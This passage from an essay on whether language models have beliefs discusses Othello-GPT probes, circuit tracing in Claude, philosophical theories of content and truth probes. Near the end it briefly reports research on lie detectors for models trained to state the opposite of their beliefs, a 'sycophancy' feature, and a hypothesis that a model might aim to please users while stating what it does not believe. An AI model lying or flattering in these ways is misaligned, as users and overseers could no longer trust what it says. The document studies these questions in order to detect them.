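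However, the last three rows favour the board. Two boards can allow the same moves even though black is ahead on one and white on the other, so a network that kept only the legal moves would have had little information about which side was ahead. The labelling test also has a weakness, because someone who sees the whole board might reasonably guess that two boards that differ by only one disc have the same label, but would lose points for this. Boards that allow the same moves are probably more alike than other boards, which could explain part of the difference between 0.458 and 0.625. The sequences came from openings of only ten moves, so we can learn little from the test about later play.

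These results are compatible with the probe results if the network's board is incomplete. A probe that classifies 99.6% of squares correctly would get all 64 right only about 77% of the time if its mistakes were independent. The missing squares may often be ones that don't affect the next move.

### Seven networks compared

If the board explains the predictions, networks with different designs might all learn to represent it similarly. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. When trained on the full set of random games, each model's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time.

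Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map that would turn one model's activations into another's for the same moves. The cosine similarity between the mapped activations and the other model's ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the models and the games, where 100% means that they point in the same direction. Yuan and Søgaard take this as strong evidence that the models share a representation of the board.

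Yuan and Søgaard's evidence for a shared board representation is weaker than it looks, because the models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, such models' top prediction was still illegal between 24% and 38% of the time, so they are unlikely to have had a reliable representation of the board in common. The models had all processed the same moves, and could resemble one another because they represented the moves or the stage of the game similarly. Yuan and Søgaard did not test whether altering the shared activations would change the predictions.

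*MetaOthello* (2026) tested networks that had learned more than one set of rules. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could change a network's representation of the board in a variant called DelFlank about as well as the variant's own probe could. So the network seems to use much the same board information for both games, even though their legal moves differ. We would expect this if the network stores the board separately from the rules, and it would be surprising if it had a separate list of shortcuts for each game.

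### One position, followed for several moves

A short game can show what would decide between the descriptions. Li and colleagues use letters for rows and numbers for columns. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. Black plays C5, which traps D5 and turns it black. White can now play C4, C6 or E6.

Suppose we edit the activations so that D5 is white again. On the changed board, C6 becomes illegal because there is no longer a black disc to trap between it and E4. B5, D3 and F5 become legal because each would trap a black disc against D5. The board description predicts all four changes from this edit. If the network had a separate rule for each move, we would have no reason to expect the four changes to occur together.

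The table follows both boards through a few more moves.

| Moves so far | Legal next moves on the real board | Legal next moves if we made D5 white after C5 |
|---|---|---|
| C5 | C4, C6, E6 | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |
| C5, E6 | F3, F4, F5, F6, F7 | D6, F4, F5, F6 |
| C5, E6, F4 | B5, C3, C4, E3, G3 | B5, C3, D3, E3, F3, G3 |
| C5, E6, F5 | C4, C6, G4, G6 | C4, C6, G4, G6 |

If Black's second move is F4, the two boards still differ at D5. But if Black plays F5, it captures D5 on the edited board, so the boards become identical and the edit should have no further effect. Someone who wrongly thought D5 was white would make the same predictions. An edit that only disturbed a few rules would be unlikely to keep having effects after F4 but not after F5.

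Li and colleagues changed the activations only for the latest move and checked only the next prediction, so their results support the first row but not the others. The edit's effect might disappear as soon as White plays E6. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer with eight layers can't update a board one move at a time through a 60-move game. It may work out the board again from the full list of moves at every turn. If so, the predictions would return to the middle column. That would be compatible with the board description, but it would show that the network uses a board at each turn without keeping it between turns. The rule list would gain support if the edit changed some later predictions in ways that fit neither column.

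### Does the network believe anything about the board?

In ordinary games, we can predict nearly everything the network does from the fact that it assigns high probability to legal moves. When researchers edit its internal board, we need to refer to that board, because the network then predicts moves that are legal on the edited board rather than in the game actually played. The board description connects the results of these edits, which a list of direct rules would leave unconnected. The late game is a partial exception because the network may also use shortcuts there.

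It doesn't follow that the network has beliefs. Nanda and colleagues call the state they change the model's "belief state of the board", and a representational realist could agree, since an inner state appears to carry information about each square and helps to cause the predictions. But the network uses the board for only one purpose, so an intentional generalisation can't explain its predictions by combining what it believes with different things it might want. The network does poorly under Bennett's unity condition for the same reason, since "it predicts the legal moves" covers its ordinary behaviour without giving it a goal.

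It is also hard to say what the states represent. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) observes that only a convention connects each token with a square. If we rotate the board 180 degrees, the starting position looks the same and every legal game becomes another legal game. We could therefore read each token as naming the opposite square, and the network trained on random games would predict legal moves just as well. The state we call "D5 is white" would then be about E4. We can say that the network tracks something with the structure of an Othello board, but this alone gives us no good reason to say that it believes D5 is white.

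## A traced circuit for a question about state capitals, with and without its labels

Othello-GPT was trained only on game moves, so studying it reveals little about how models recall ordinary facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found that the model works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas, as a person probably would. It also goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" because the two names often appear together.

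### How the tracing works

In a language model, attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and MLP layers process the information at each position. Single units in an MLP layer are hard to label because most respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the replacement model, to reproduce what the MLP layers do. It has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it.

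Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the arithmetic. For each prompt, they keep the attention layers as they were in the original run. A feature's input is then a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features:

h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + ...

Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations of two earlier features, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights that connect them to this one. The feature is active only if h exceeds its threshold. Suppose the activations are 4 and 2, the weights are 0.5 and 1.5, and the threshold is 3. Then h is 5 and the feature is active. If we change the first activation from 4 to −4, h falls to 1 and the feature switches off.

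The researchers draw these contributions as arrows in a graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the features and arrows that contribute least to the answer. The researchers then group features with related labels by hand. None of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the resulting graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, and the "capital" features activate a group called "say a capital", which makes the names of capitals more likely. "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin". The graph also shows the shortcut, as direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin".

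This graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Claude completed the prompt with something other than a capital. They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features responded to California. When they replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with these, Claude answered "Sacramento". Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, and in those cases the new features did not stand for a US state.

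The researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they did not fit the labels to the results. But they estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to publish. Even in those cases, they say they uncovered a small fraction of the mechanism.

Part of the problem is that the replacement model is a rough copy. In tests on a smaller model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest copy predicted the same next token as the original for half the prompts. They can make the two agree on any one prompt by adding correction terms, but nobody can interpret those terms. When they changed the same features in the copy and the original, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers.

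The method also can't explain why the attention layers attend where they do. When Claude answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces its answer to the letter beside "1945", but doesn't show how Claude recognised 1945 as the right year.

### The same graph without its labels

Suppose we replace the groups' labels with numbers. "Dallas" becomes group 1, "capital" 2, "Texas" 3, "say a capital" 4, "say Austin" 5 and "California" 6.

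| With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|
| Suppressing "Dallas" weakens "Texas" but hardly affects "say a capital". | Suppressing group 1 weakens group 3 but hardly affects group 4. |
| Suppressing "capital" weakens "say a capital" but hardly affects "Texas". | Suppressing group 2 weakens group 4 but hardly affects group 3. |
| Replacing "Texas" with "California" changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento. | Replacing group 3 with group 6 changes the answer from one token to another. |

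Removing the labels doesn't change the weights or activations, so we can still calculate everything we could before. We can even predict the new answer without knowing any geography. Group 6 came from the Oakland prompt, where the model answered "Sacramento", so we might expect the same answer after the swap.

This rule would probably fail for other questions. Suppose we ask which river runs through Dallas. If group 3 represents Texas, replacing it should have little effect on the answer, because the question is about the city. Under the rule, however, the model would answer as if we had asked about Oakland. We could correct the rule by tracing each new prompt to see whether group 3 contributes to the answer, but the tracing method often fails. To predict in advance where the swap will matter, we have to sort the questions by whether they are about the state or the city.

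We also can't explain from the numbers alone why differently worded prompts activate the same features. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. When they replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in the right language each time. The overlap between the three lists of numbers looks like a coincidence until we use the labels to say that all three prompts ask the same thing.

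The model's training could also explain the overlap. Sentences about small things continue in similar ways in French and English, so a network that has to predict both can use fewer weights by sharing features between them. This explanation requires a way to match French words with English ones, but computer scientists can do that without a dictionary, using patterns in large amounts of text. It is a serious alternative to the explanation from meaning, at least for languages with plenty of text.

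The labels also influence which features the researchers group together. In a graph for a question about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues put a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" into the "Michael Jordan" group, because it played the same part in that prompt as the group's other features. They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" to look for a feature that makes it say the word, but no single feature was active for all twelve. So a label such as "Texas" may name several features that researchers grouped because they share a meaning that matters for the prompt, rather than any one thing that the replacement model has found.

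The published circuit is therefore partly an intentional description. Its weights and arrows are formal, and a label like "say Austin" only describes an effect on the output, but the label "Texas" describes what a group of features represents. We can replace that label with a list of the features in the group. The result is a non-intentional description of what happened on one prompt, and it keeps all the information about the mechanism that was in the labelled version. But the list may not fit another prompt. Of the 27 multilingual features, only 10 were important enough to stay in the graphs for all three languages.

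### Stich's syntactic theory

In his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stich argued that psychologists do not need contents. Under his syntactic theory of mind, they would assign a formula to each inner state and express their laws in terms of the formulas' shapes. For example, a person with belief-like states that have the formulas "if A then B" and "A" will usually come to have one with the formula "B".

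Pylyshyn objected that such theories miss generalisations. Stich replied that this is true of physical descriptions, but that a law about shapes can cover people whose brains differ. He also thought that a psychology based on contents misses generalisations of its own. In his view, when we say that someone believes that p, we mean that her state resembles the one we would express by saying "p", so such descriptions work badly for people whose minds are very unlike ours. He described Mrs T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss, who could still say that President McKinley was assassinated but could not say whether he was dead, so it is hard to decide what she believed. Yet if someone told her "If McKinley was assassinated, he is buried in Ohio", she might well conclude that he is buried in Ohio, and a law about shapes covers this inference.

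The traced circuits offer Stich some support. We can state a regularity in the model's inner states, such as "Groups 3 and 4 together activate group 5", without mentioning their contents. Language models also resemble Mrs T in some ways, since they may complete one sentence correctly and fail on another that follows from it.

But Stich's laws need formulas with parts in a definite order, and a set of active features has no order. The laws are also hard to apply to more than one system, as with the grocery shoppers whose inner symbols differed. To find group 3 in another model, Stich would look for a group with the same causes and effects, but none will match exactly. In practice, researchers look for features that respond to text about Texas.

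Stich could answer that "text that contains *Texas*, *Dallas* or *Houston*" is itself a formal description. That reply works fairly well for place names but would work much less well for the fire prompts, one of which was only a log of smoke alarms and temperatures.

### Egan's view that content is a gloss

Egan, who defended beliefs against Ramsey, Stich and Garon, has a different reason for thinking the labels are dispensable. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), she argues that the core of a computational theory is the mathematical function a system computes and how the system computes it. Saying that the system's states are about edges or faces adds a gloss, which helps us understand how computing this function lets the system do something that interests us, such as seeing. Her best-known example is David Marr's theory of vision, in which the early visual system applies a mathematical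 filter to the pattern of light on the retina. In our surroundings, the result usually marks the edges of objects. If the same mechanism were part of an ear, it would compute the same function, but we would give it a different gloss.

Claude's method of addition fits this view well. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the rough size of the sum and separately works out its last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and so had to end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If we count 1959 as the journal's year zero, volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year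 changed to 1998. The function is the same in each case, though we would say it concerns minutes in one and years in another.

In this case the mathematics was also more reliable than the label. From text examples alone, Ameisen and colleagues mistakenly concluded that a feature of this kind represented sums ending in 5. They found the mistake by plotting the feature's activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99.

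Egan still accepts that a computing system's states represent the function's numerical inputs and outputs, and she considers this mathematical content essential to the theory. Her core theory of Claude's addition would mention numbers but not minutes or years.

Egan's view is harder to apply to the Dallas prompt. Marr's filter and the last digit of a sum both have short formulas, so we can use the mathematics to predict new cases and could manage without the gloss. Nobody has a short formula for the "Texas" features. We have only a very large number of weights, and we use the label to predict which new questions the features will matter for. Egan can accept this, because a gloss may be indispensable to us without being part of how the system works. She could then agree with Pylyshyn that we would miss regularities if we didn't attribute contents, but deny that this makes contents a real feature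 of the system.

### A "Texas" feature is not yet a belief

Even a correct label shows only that Claude is representing Texas. Chalmers calls the search for the concepts a system represents conceptual interpretability. He distinguishes it from propositional interpretability, which aims to find out which propositions a system represents and whether it believes them, wants them to be true or has some other attitude to them. The "Texas" features might be active when Claude states that Austin is the capital of Texas, when it denies that Houston is, and when it writes a story in which Texas has no capital.

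A list of active concepts also leaves out how they are combined, as the example of *kill* and *humans* showed. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues that partly solves this problem. They trained one probe to detect names and another to detect countries, then matched each name to its country by the values they share in a certain part of the activations. This let them read off, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. The method works only for types of statement chosen in advance, and it does not detect attitudes.

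Chalmers would like a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. No existing method comes close to producing one for a language model. Some labels don't even stand for concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature labelled "sycophancy" that is active when the model flatters people, but Chalmers points out that a system can flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

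The traced circuit is a little closer to a proposition than a single feature is. If Claude has a standing belief that Austin is the capital of Texas, the best place to look for it is in the weights through which "Texas" and "say a capital" activate "say Austin". But we would expect the same weights in a system that had only learned which name people write after "the capital of Texas is". The weights also work in only one direction, from Texas to Austin, like the facts researchers edited in GPT-2 XL.

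### Contents that the model could name

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, label activations without relying on anyone's reading of examples. For each token in the vocabulary, they look for the direction in which a small change to the activations would most raise that token's score, at that point or later in the text. They average this over a thousand prompts and use the token itself as the label for the resulting direction.

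In one of their prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. It answers "8", and in its middle layers the "spider" direction is strongly active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then exchange the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. If v₁ and v₂ are the two directions, and the activations h contain the amounts c₁ and c₂ of them, the new activations are

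h′ = h + (c₂ − c₁)(v₁ − v₂)

If h contains 5 of "spider" and 1 of "ant", for example, the exchange leaves 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and changes nothing else in h. Claude then answers "6".

Across 50 of these two-step prompts, the exchange made the expected new answer the most likely one in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers. This suggests that the model uses the animal to get to the number, and that the effect isn't just due to some "8" mixed into the "spider" direction.

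The researchers also tested whether these directions affect the answer more than the rest of the activations do. They trained ordinary probes for the unspoken middle step and split each probe into a part made up of nameable directions and a remainder. The nameable part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, but over 90 prompts, swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the nameable part was held fixed. So in these tasks, the answer depended mostly on contents that the model could put into words.

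Another test used the same exchange for different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" made Claude give China's capital, language and continent when asked about France's. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the expected answer came first in 76, or in 101 when the strength of the exchange was doubled. The exchange worked best for countries and worst for number words.

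These results support the belief description, but they also suggest the best content-free alternative so far. The "spider" direction is defined by its effect on a string of letters, and the same method finds it in three models with different weights. We can say that, after we exchange one word's direction for another's, a model answers as if the prompt had contained the new word. To predict "6", we could run the model on a question about an ant's legs without knowing what an ant is.

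We can't use this rule to predict which prompts will activate "spider". We can run the model and look, but predicting the result requires knowing that spiders spin webs. The rule is also hard to extend to translation. When Claude gave the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" were active, and replacing them with those for "long" and "longer" changed its answer to the Chinese word for "long". A rule about strings of letters would need a list matching English words to Chinese ones. The basic method covers only words that are single tokens, so it leaves out many contents.

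The belief description also makes some wrong predictions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked which language the passage was in, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. The results were much the same for eight passages. Saying that Claude now believes the passage is in French correctly predicts the first two results but not the last two.

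This does not show that Claude has no belief about the language. A Catalan speaker who has been told that her language is called Occitan will give the wrong name when asked, but she will still speak good Catalan, because she does not have to think about a language's name to speak it. Gurnee and colleagues found that nameable contents control reports and reasoning but not everything the model does with the same information. They compare this with a theory of consciousness, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Since people have many beliefs that they are not conscious of at a given moment, we can ask about Claude's beliefs without settling whether the comparison holds.

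### Do inner workings matter for belief?

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that large language models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that their defence is neutral about consciousness. Cappelen and Dever begin with what the models plainly do. ChatGPT answers questions, answering a question takes knowledge, and whoever knows something believes it. They also argue that findings about inner workings are neither necessary nor sufficient for mental states. Such findings are not necessary, because people knew about one another's beliefs long before anyone had studied a brain. A circuit from Dallas through Texas to Austin is not sufficient either, because one could build it into a device that only completes this kind of sentence.

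Critics will say that a language model, like Block's giant lookup table, doesn't answer questions in the sense that requires knowledge. Circuit findings are useful here even if Cappelen and Dever are right, because something can be good evidence for a belief without being necessary or sufficient for it. In Claude, a single swap changed the answers about France's capital, language and continent together, so these answers share part of their route through the system. Bennett mentioned this requirement, and the lookup table doesn't meet it. The swap often failed outside the country questions, so it is good evidence of a shared route for some facts about countries but much weaker evidence for facts about numbers.

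## Truth probes and whether a model's beliefs have determinate content

To believe that Austin is the capital of Texas, a model has to take that statement to be true. Researchers look for this with truth probes, which are meant to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true. A reliable truth probe would give representational realists much of what they ask for. It could also help us find out what a model believes when it says something else.

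### Training a probe on Paris

Suppose we give a model the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." and record its activations at the full stop, where the model can draw on the whole sentence. We do the same with "The city of Paris is in Australia." We then give the probe both sets of activations, labelled "true" and "false", but not the sentences.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used a linear probe that computes

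p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations, μ is their average over the training sentences, and w contains one weight for each activation. The function σ turns any number into a probability, so p is the probability that the sentence is true. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, h has 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers.

If the activation vector had only two numbers, it might be (3, 1) for the French sentence and (1, 1) for the Australian one. Subtracting their average, (2, 1), leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0). With w = (2, 0), the probe gives the French sentence a 0.88 probability of being true and the Australian one 0.12. Training adjusts w to fit the labels as well as possible, and researchers call the resulting w a truth direction.

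Many directions would separate a single pair, so Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 sentences about cities and tested on another 478. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every true sentence scores lower than every false one. On simple sentences about cities, their probes were nearly perfect from the fourth layer on.

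### What happened when researchers added "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that probes could separate true from false statements with high accuracy. Their sentences included "Penguins can fly" but not negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

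Four sentences show what may have gone wrong.

| Sentence | Is it true? | Do the city and the country go together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia. | no | no |
| Paris is not in Australia. | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France. | no | yes |

If we train a probe only on the first two sentences, a direction that records whether the city and the country go together will fit the labels as well as one that records truth. The city-country direction will misclassify both negated sentences.

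Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that in larger models a linear direction separated true from false statements across different topics and sentence structures. But the best direction for plain sentences about cities sometimes differed from the best one for negated sentences. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that there are two directions. One follows truth whether or not the sentence contains "not", and the other reverses when it does. The second behaves like the last column of the table.

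Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the general truth direction and the one that reverses on negated sentences changes from layer to layer. In layers 4 to 10, their probe for plain sentences had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, each accounted for about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions is a stage in the computation rather than the model's settled way of representing truth.

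### Four conditions for a belief-like state

We can often find out what a person believes by offering a bet, but a language model can't receive the payout. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for beliefs in the model's activations. They set four conditions for a belief-like representation, and a state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the state to be correct for most statements on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Otherwise beliefs would not help to explain why the model performs so well. Probes meet this condition for simple facts. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested a probe that separated true from false statements well but also confidently labelled as true or false most statements that were neither. So a high score on true and false statements doesn't show that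 a probe can detect when the model has no view.

Coherence requires the state to fit with related states. If the model believes a statement, it should disbelieve the negation and give the same verdict on a paraphrase. The method should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". The early probes failed this condition, but in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained only on plain sentences about cities worked well on negations and on pairs joined by "and". There is also some behavioural support, since *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, found that larger models more often passed consistency checks when asked for their beliefs.

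Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the state work for different subjects. Poulis and colleagues' results for layer 25 are mixed.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52 | facts about cities | 0.96 |
| counting how many of five cities are in a country | the same task | 0.82 |
| counting how many of two cities are in a country | the same task with five cities | 0.57 |
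| sums with two operations | sums with three operations | below 0.65 |

The first result is striking because a city's location has little to do with addition. But the probe for two cities performed close to chance on five, although another probe recovered the answers from the same activations fairly well. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also changed the best direction, making it almost perpendicular to the one for the fact alone.

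Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found some directions that work across many kinds of truth and others that work for only one. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed how useful general directions can be. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes trained on simple facts generally did better on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as partly a practical condition. If we understood why more complex sentences need later layers, we could read them all by one method.

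Use requires the model to rely on the state as it would on a belief. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, someone going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should recommend the newspaper. In a simpler test, Marks and Tegmark could change a model's verdict on whether a statement was true by altering the candidate truth direction. This shows that the direction affects such judgements, but not that it guides the model's advice in cases like the umbrella example.

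*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) provides evidence that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements can also help predict whether a model will take back its own answers. The probes' readings of those answers could differ from the facts, as we would expect if they reflect the model's own judgement.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. He used the reasoning they wrote before answering to check what they believed. Probes that had detected lies told on instruction did much worse on these models. A judge that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. He concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about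 what models believe.

### Representations without a settled way of acting

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have representations on most leading theories of representation. Models' inner states carry information, affect what the models write, support some everyday patterns of reasoning, and can share the structure of the things they represent. For instance, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids of 0s with a single 1 and asked where the 1 was. After examples that used only north and east, the model could also answer for south and west. It could do this even on rotated grids, where the usual words no longer fitted, so memorised descriptions are an unlikely explanation.

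Some theories also require a representation to have a function it got from natural selection or a similar process. Goldstein and Levinstein think training is similar enough, because it keeps the weights that reduce the model's errors.

They are less sure that models have beliefs, because beliefs also have to combine with desires to produce action. A model that writes and tests software over many steps seems to have goals and plans, but its user set the goals, and it usually starts the next session with no memory of them. Small changes in a prompt can also change what a model does. If its behaviour comes from a patchwork of training and instructions, it may have no stable set of desires for its beliefs to combine with.

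Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem of instability. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Alternatively, the model might have one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes output statements it does not believe. The second reply requires evidence of belief that doesn't depend on the model's output. Probes could provide it, but Cooney's results suggest that they are least reliable in the cases where this reply relies on them.

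### One hundred sentences

Even a probe that met all four conditions might not be detecting whether the model takes a sentence to be true. For most sentences, "true" gives the same labels as "widely believed" or "what experts say". If the three sets of labels differed on only five of 100 test sentences, a probe that perfectly tracked what is widely believed would still match the "true" labels on at least 95.

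| Sentences | True? | Widely believed? | Do experts say so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 ordinary sentences, such as "Paris is in France" | the three readings agree | the three readings agree | the three readings agree |
| 4 popular mistakes, such as "People use only a tenth of their brains" | no | yes | no |
| 1 mistake that experts share with the public | no | yes | yes |

A probe that followed truth perfectly would get all 100 sentences right. One that followed expert opinion would get 99, and one that followed popular belief would get 95. Real probes also make random errors. If each probe misread 3% of sentences, the average scores would be about 97 for truth, 96 for expert opinion and 92 for popular belief. We could hardly tell the first two probes apart by their total scores.

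The five sentences are more informative on their own. If the probe marks the four popular mistakes as false, we can reject the reading "widely believed". To reject "what experts say", we need the fifth sentence, but we can label it correctly only if we know that the experts are wrong. Researchers usually take their labels from expert-approved sources, so their test sets will rarely contain such a sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein give further readings that fit the usual data, such as "true and easily verifiable online".

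Training only on the 95 ordinary sentences creates a further difficulty. Suppose the model has separate numbers for truth and popular belief. The first, t, is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The second, b, is 1 for a widely believed sentence and −1 for any other. A probe that uses both computes the score

w₁t + w₂b

On these sentences t and b are equal, so only the sum of the weights affects the fit. Training usually also penalises large weights. If the penalty is w₁² + w₂², training makes the two weights equal, because that gives the smallest penalty for a given sum. On a popular mistake, t is −1 and b is 1, so the score is 0 and the probe gives a probability of 0.5, even though the model would have represented truth perfectly.

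Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran an experiment close to this test in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters, such as Darwin, and wrote false statements that each character would have believed, including "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". On their scale, 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. After training, the period's false beliefs scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements accepted both then and now. Training had raised the score for the false beliefs by only 0.05, so it must have been about 0.38 beforehand.

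These mistakes therefore scored well above ordinary falsehoods before the model had learned to play any character. The probe would give this result if it mixed truth with past or present acceptance, or if the model was less sure about the aether than about Paris. The role also had some effect, since for all 15 characters, falsehoods that the character would have believed kept higher scores, relative to their starting scores, than falsehoods he would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be reading something only related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

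### Rabbits, zebras and painted mules

W. V. Quine raised a more general version of this problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since one is present whenever the other is. She might point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai, but to understand the answer she has to translate their word for "same", and she can translate it to fit either meaning. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers were disposed to say, with no further fact to make one of them correct.

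The four popular mistakes can supply evidence that the other 95 sentences lack. Quine's claim goes beyond missing evidence. He argues that several translations would still fit even if we had all the evidence about people's behaviour, and that no fact would settle which one is correct.

We can adjust our account of a model in much the same way, by changing the desire along with the belief. Suppose a model says that Austin is the capital of Texas. It may believe this and want to tell the truth, or it may believe that reference books say so and want to repeat what they say. Both accounts predict the same answer to every question on which the books are right.

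Fodor's disjunction problem is that if a state means whatever causes it, it seems the state can never be mistaken. If zebras and cleverly painted mules both cause a certain state in a person, we want to say that the state means "zebra" and is mistaken when a painted mule causes it. But if its meaning includes all its causes, it seems to mean "zebra or painted mule", which is correct in both cases. The same problem arises when a truth direction responds to a false sentence that many people believe. The direction might represent truth and be wrong about the sentence, or it might represent "true or widely believed" and be right.

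Fodor's answer, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, was that painted mules cause the state only because zebras do, and not the other way round. Applied to a language model, this answer may not imply that the direction represents truth. If almost everyone had written that Paris was in Australia, a model trained on their text would probably have treated that sentence as true. So the direction may respond to "Paris is in France" only because people write it.

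But models can also work out truths that nobody has written down. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sums with two operations, many of which have probably never appeared in any text. When they included an instruction to judge correctness, the probe separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. This is good evidence against the interpretation that the probe detects what people often write, though it does not rule out that it detects what an expert would say, since an expert could also do the sums.

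### Believing something and acting as if it were true

A hiker finds a mushroom she thinks is probably harmless, but she treats it as poisonous when she plans dinner. Philosophers say she accepts that it is poisonous without believing it. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, while belief should depend on the evidence and stay the same across settings.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current probes are too coarse to distinguish what a model believes from what it merely accepts. Something a model merely accepts can affect its output, cover many subjects and be fairly coherent, so it could meet most of the four conditions. They also point out that researchers choose which concept to look for. In the Othello experiments, probing for "mine" and "yours" gave very different results from probing for "black" and "white",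 and probing for "widely believed by experts" might give different results from probing for "true".

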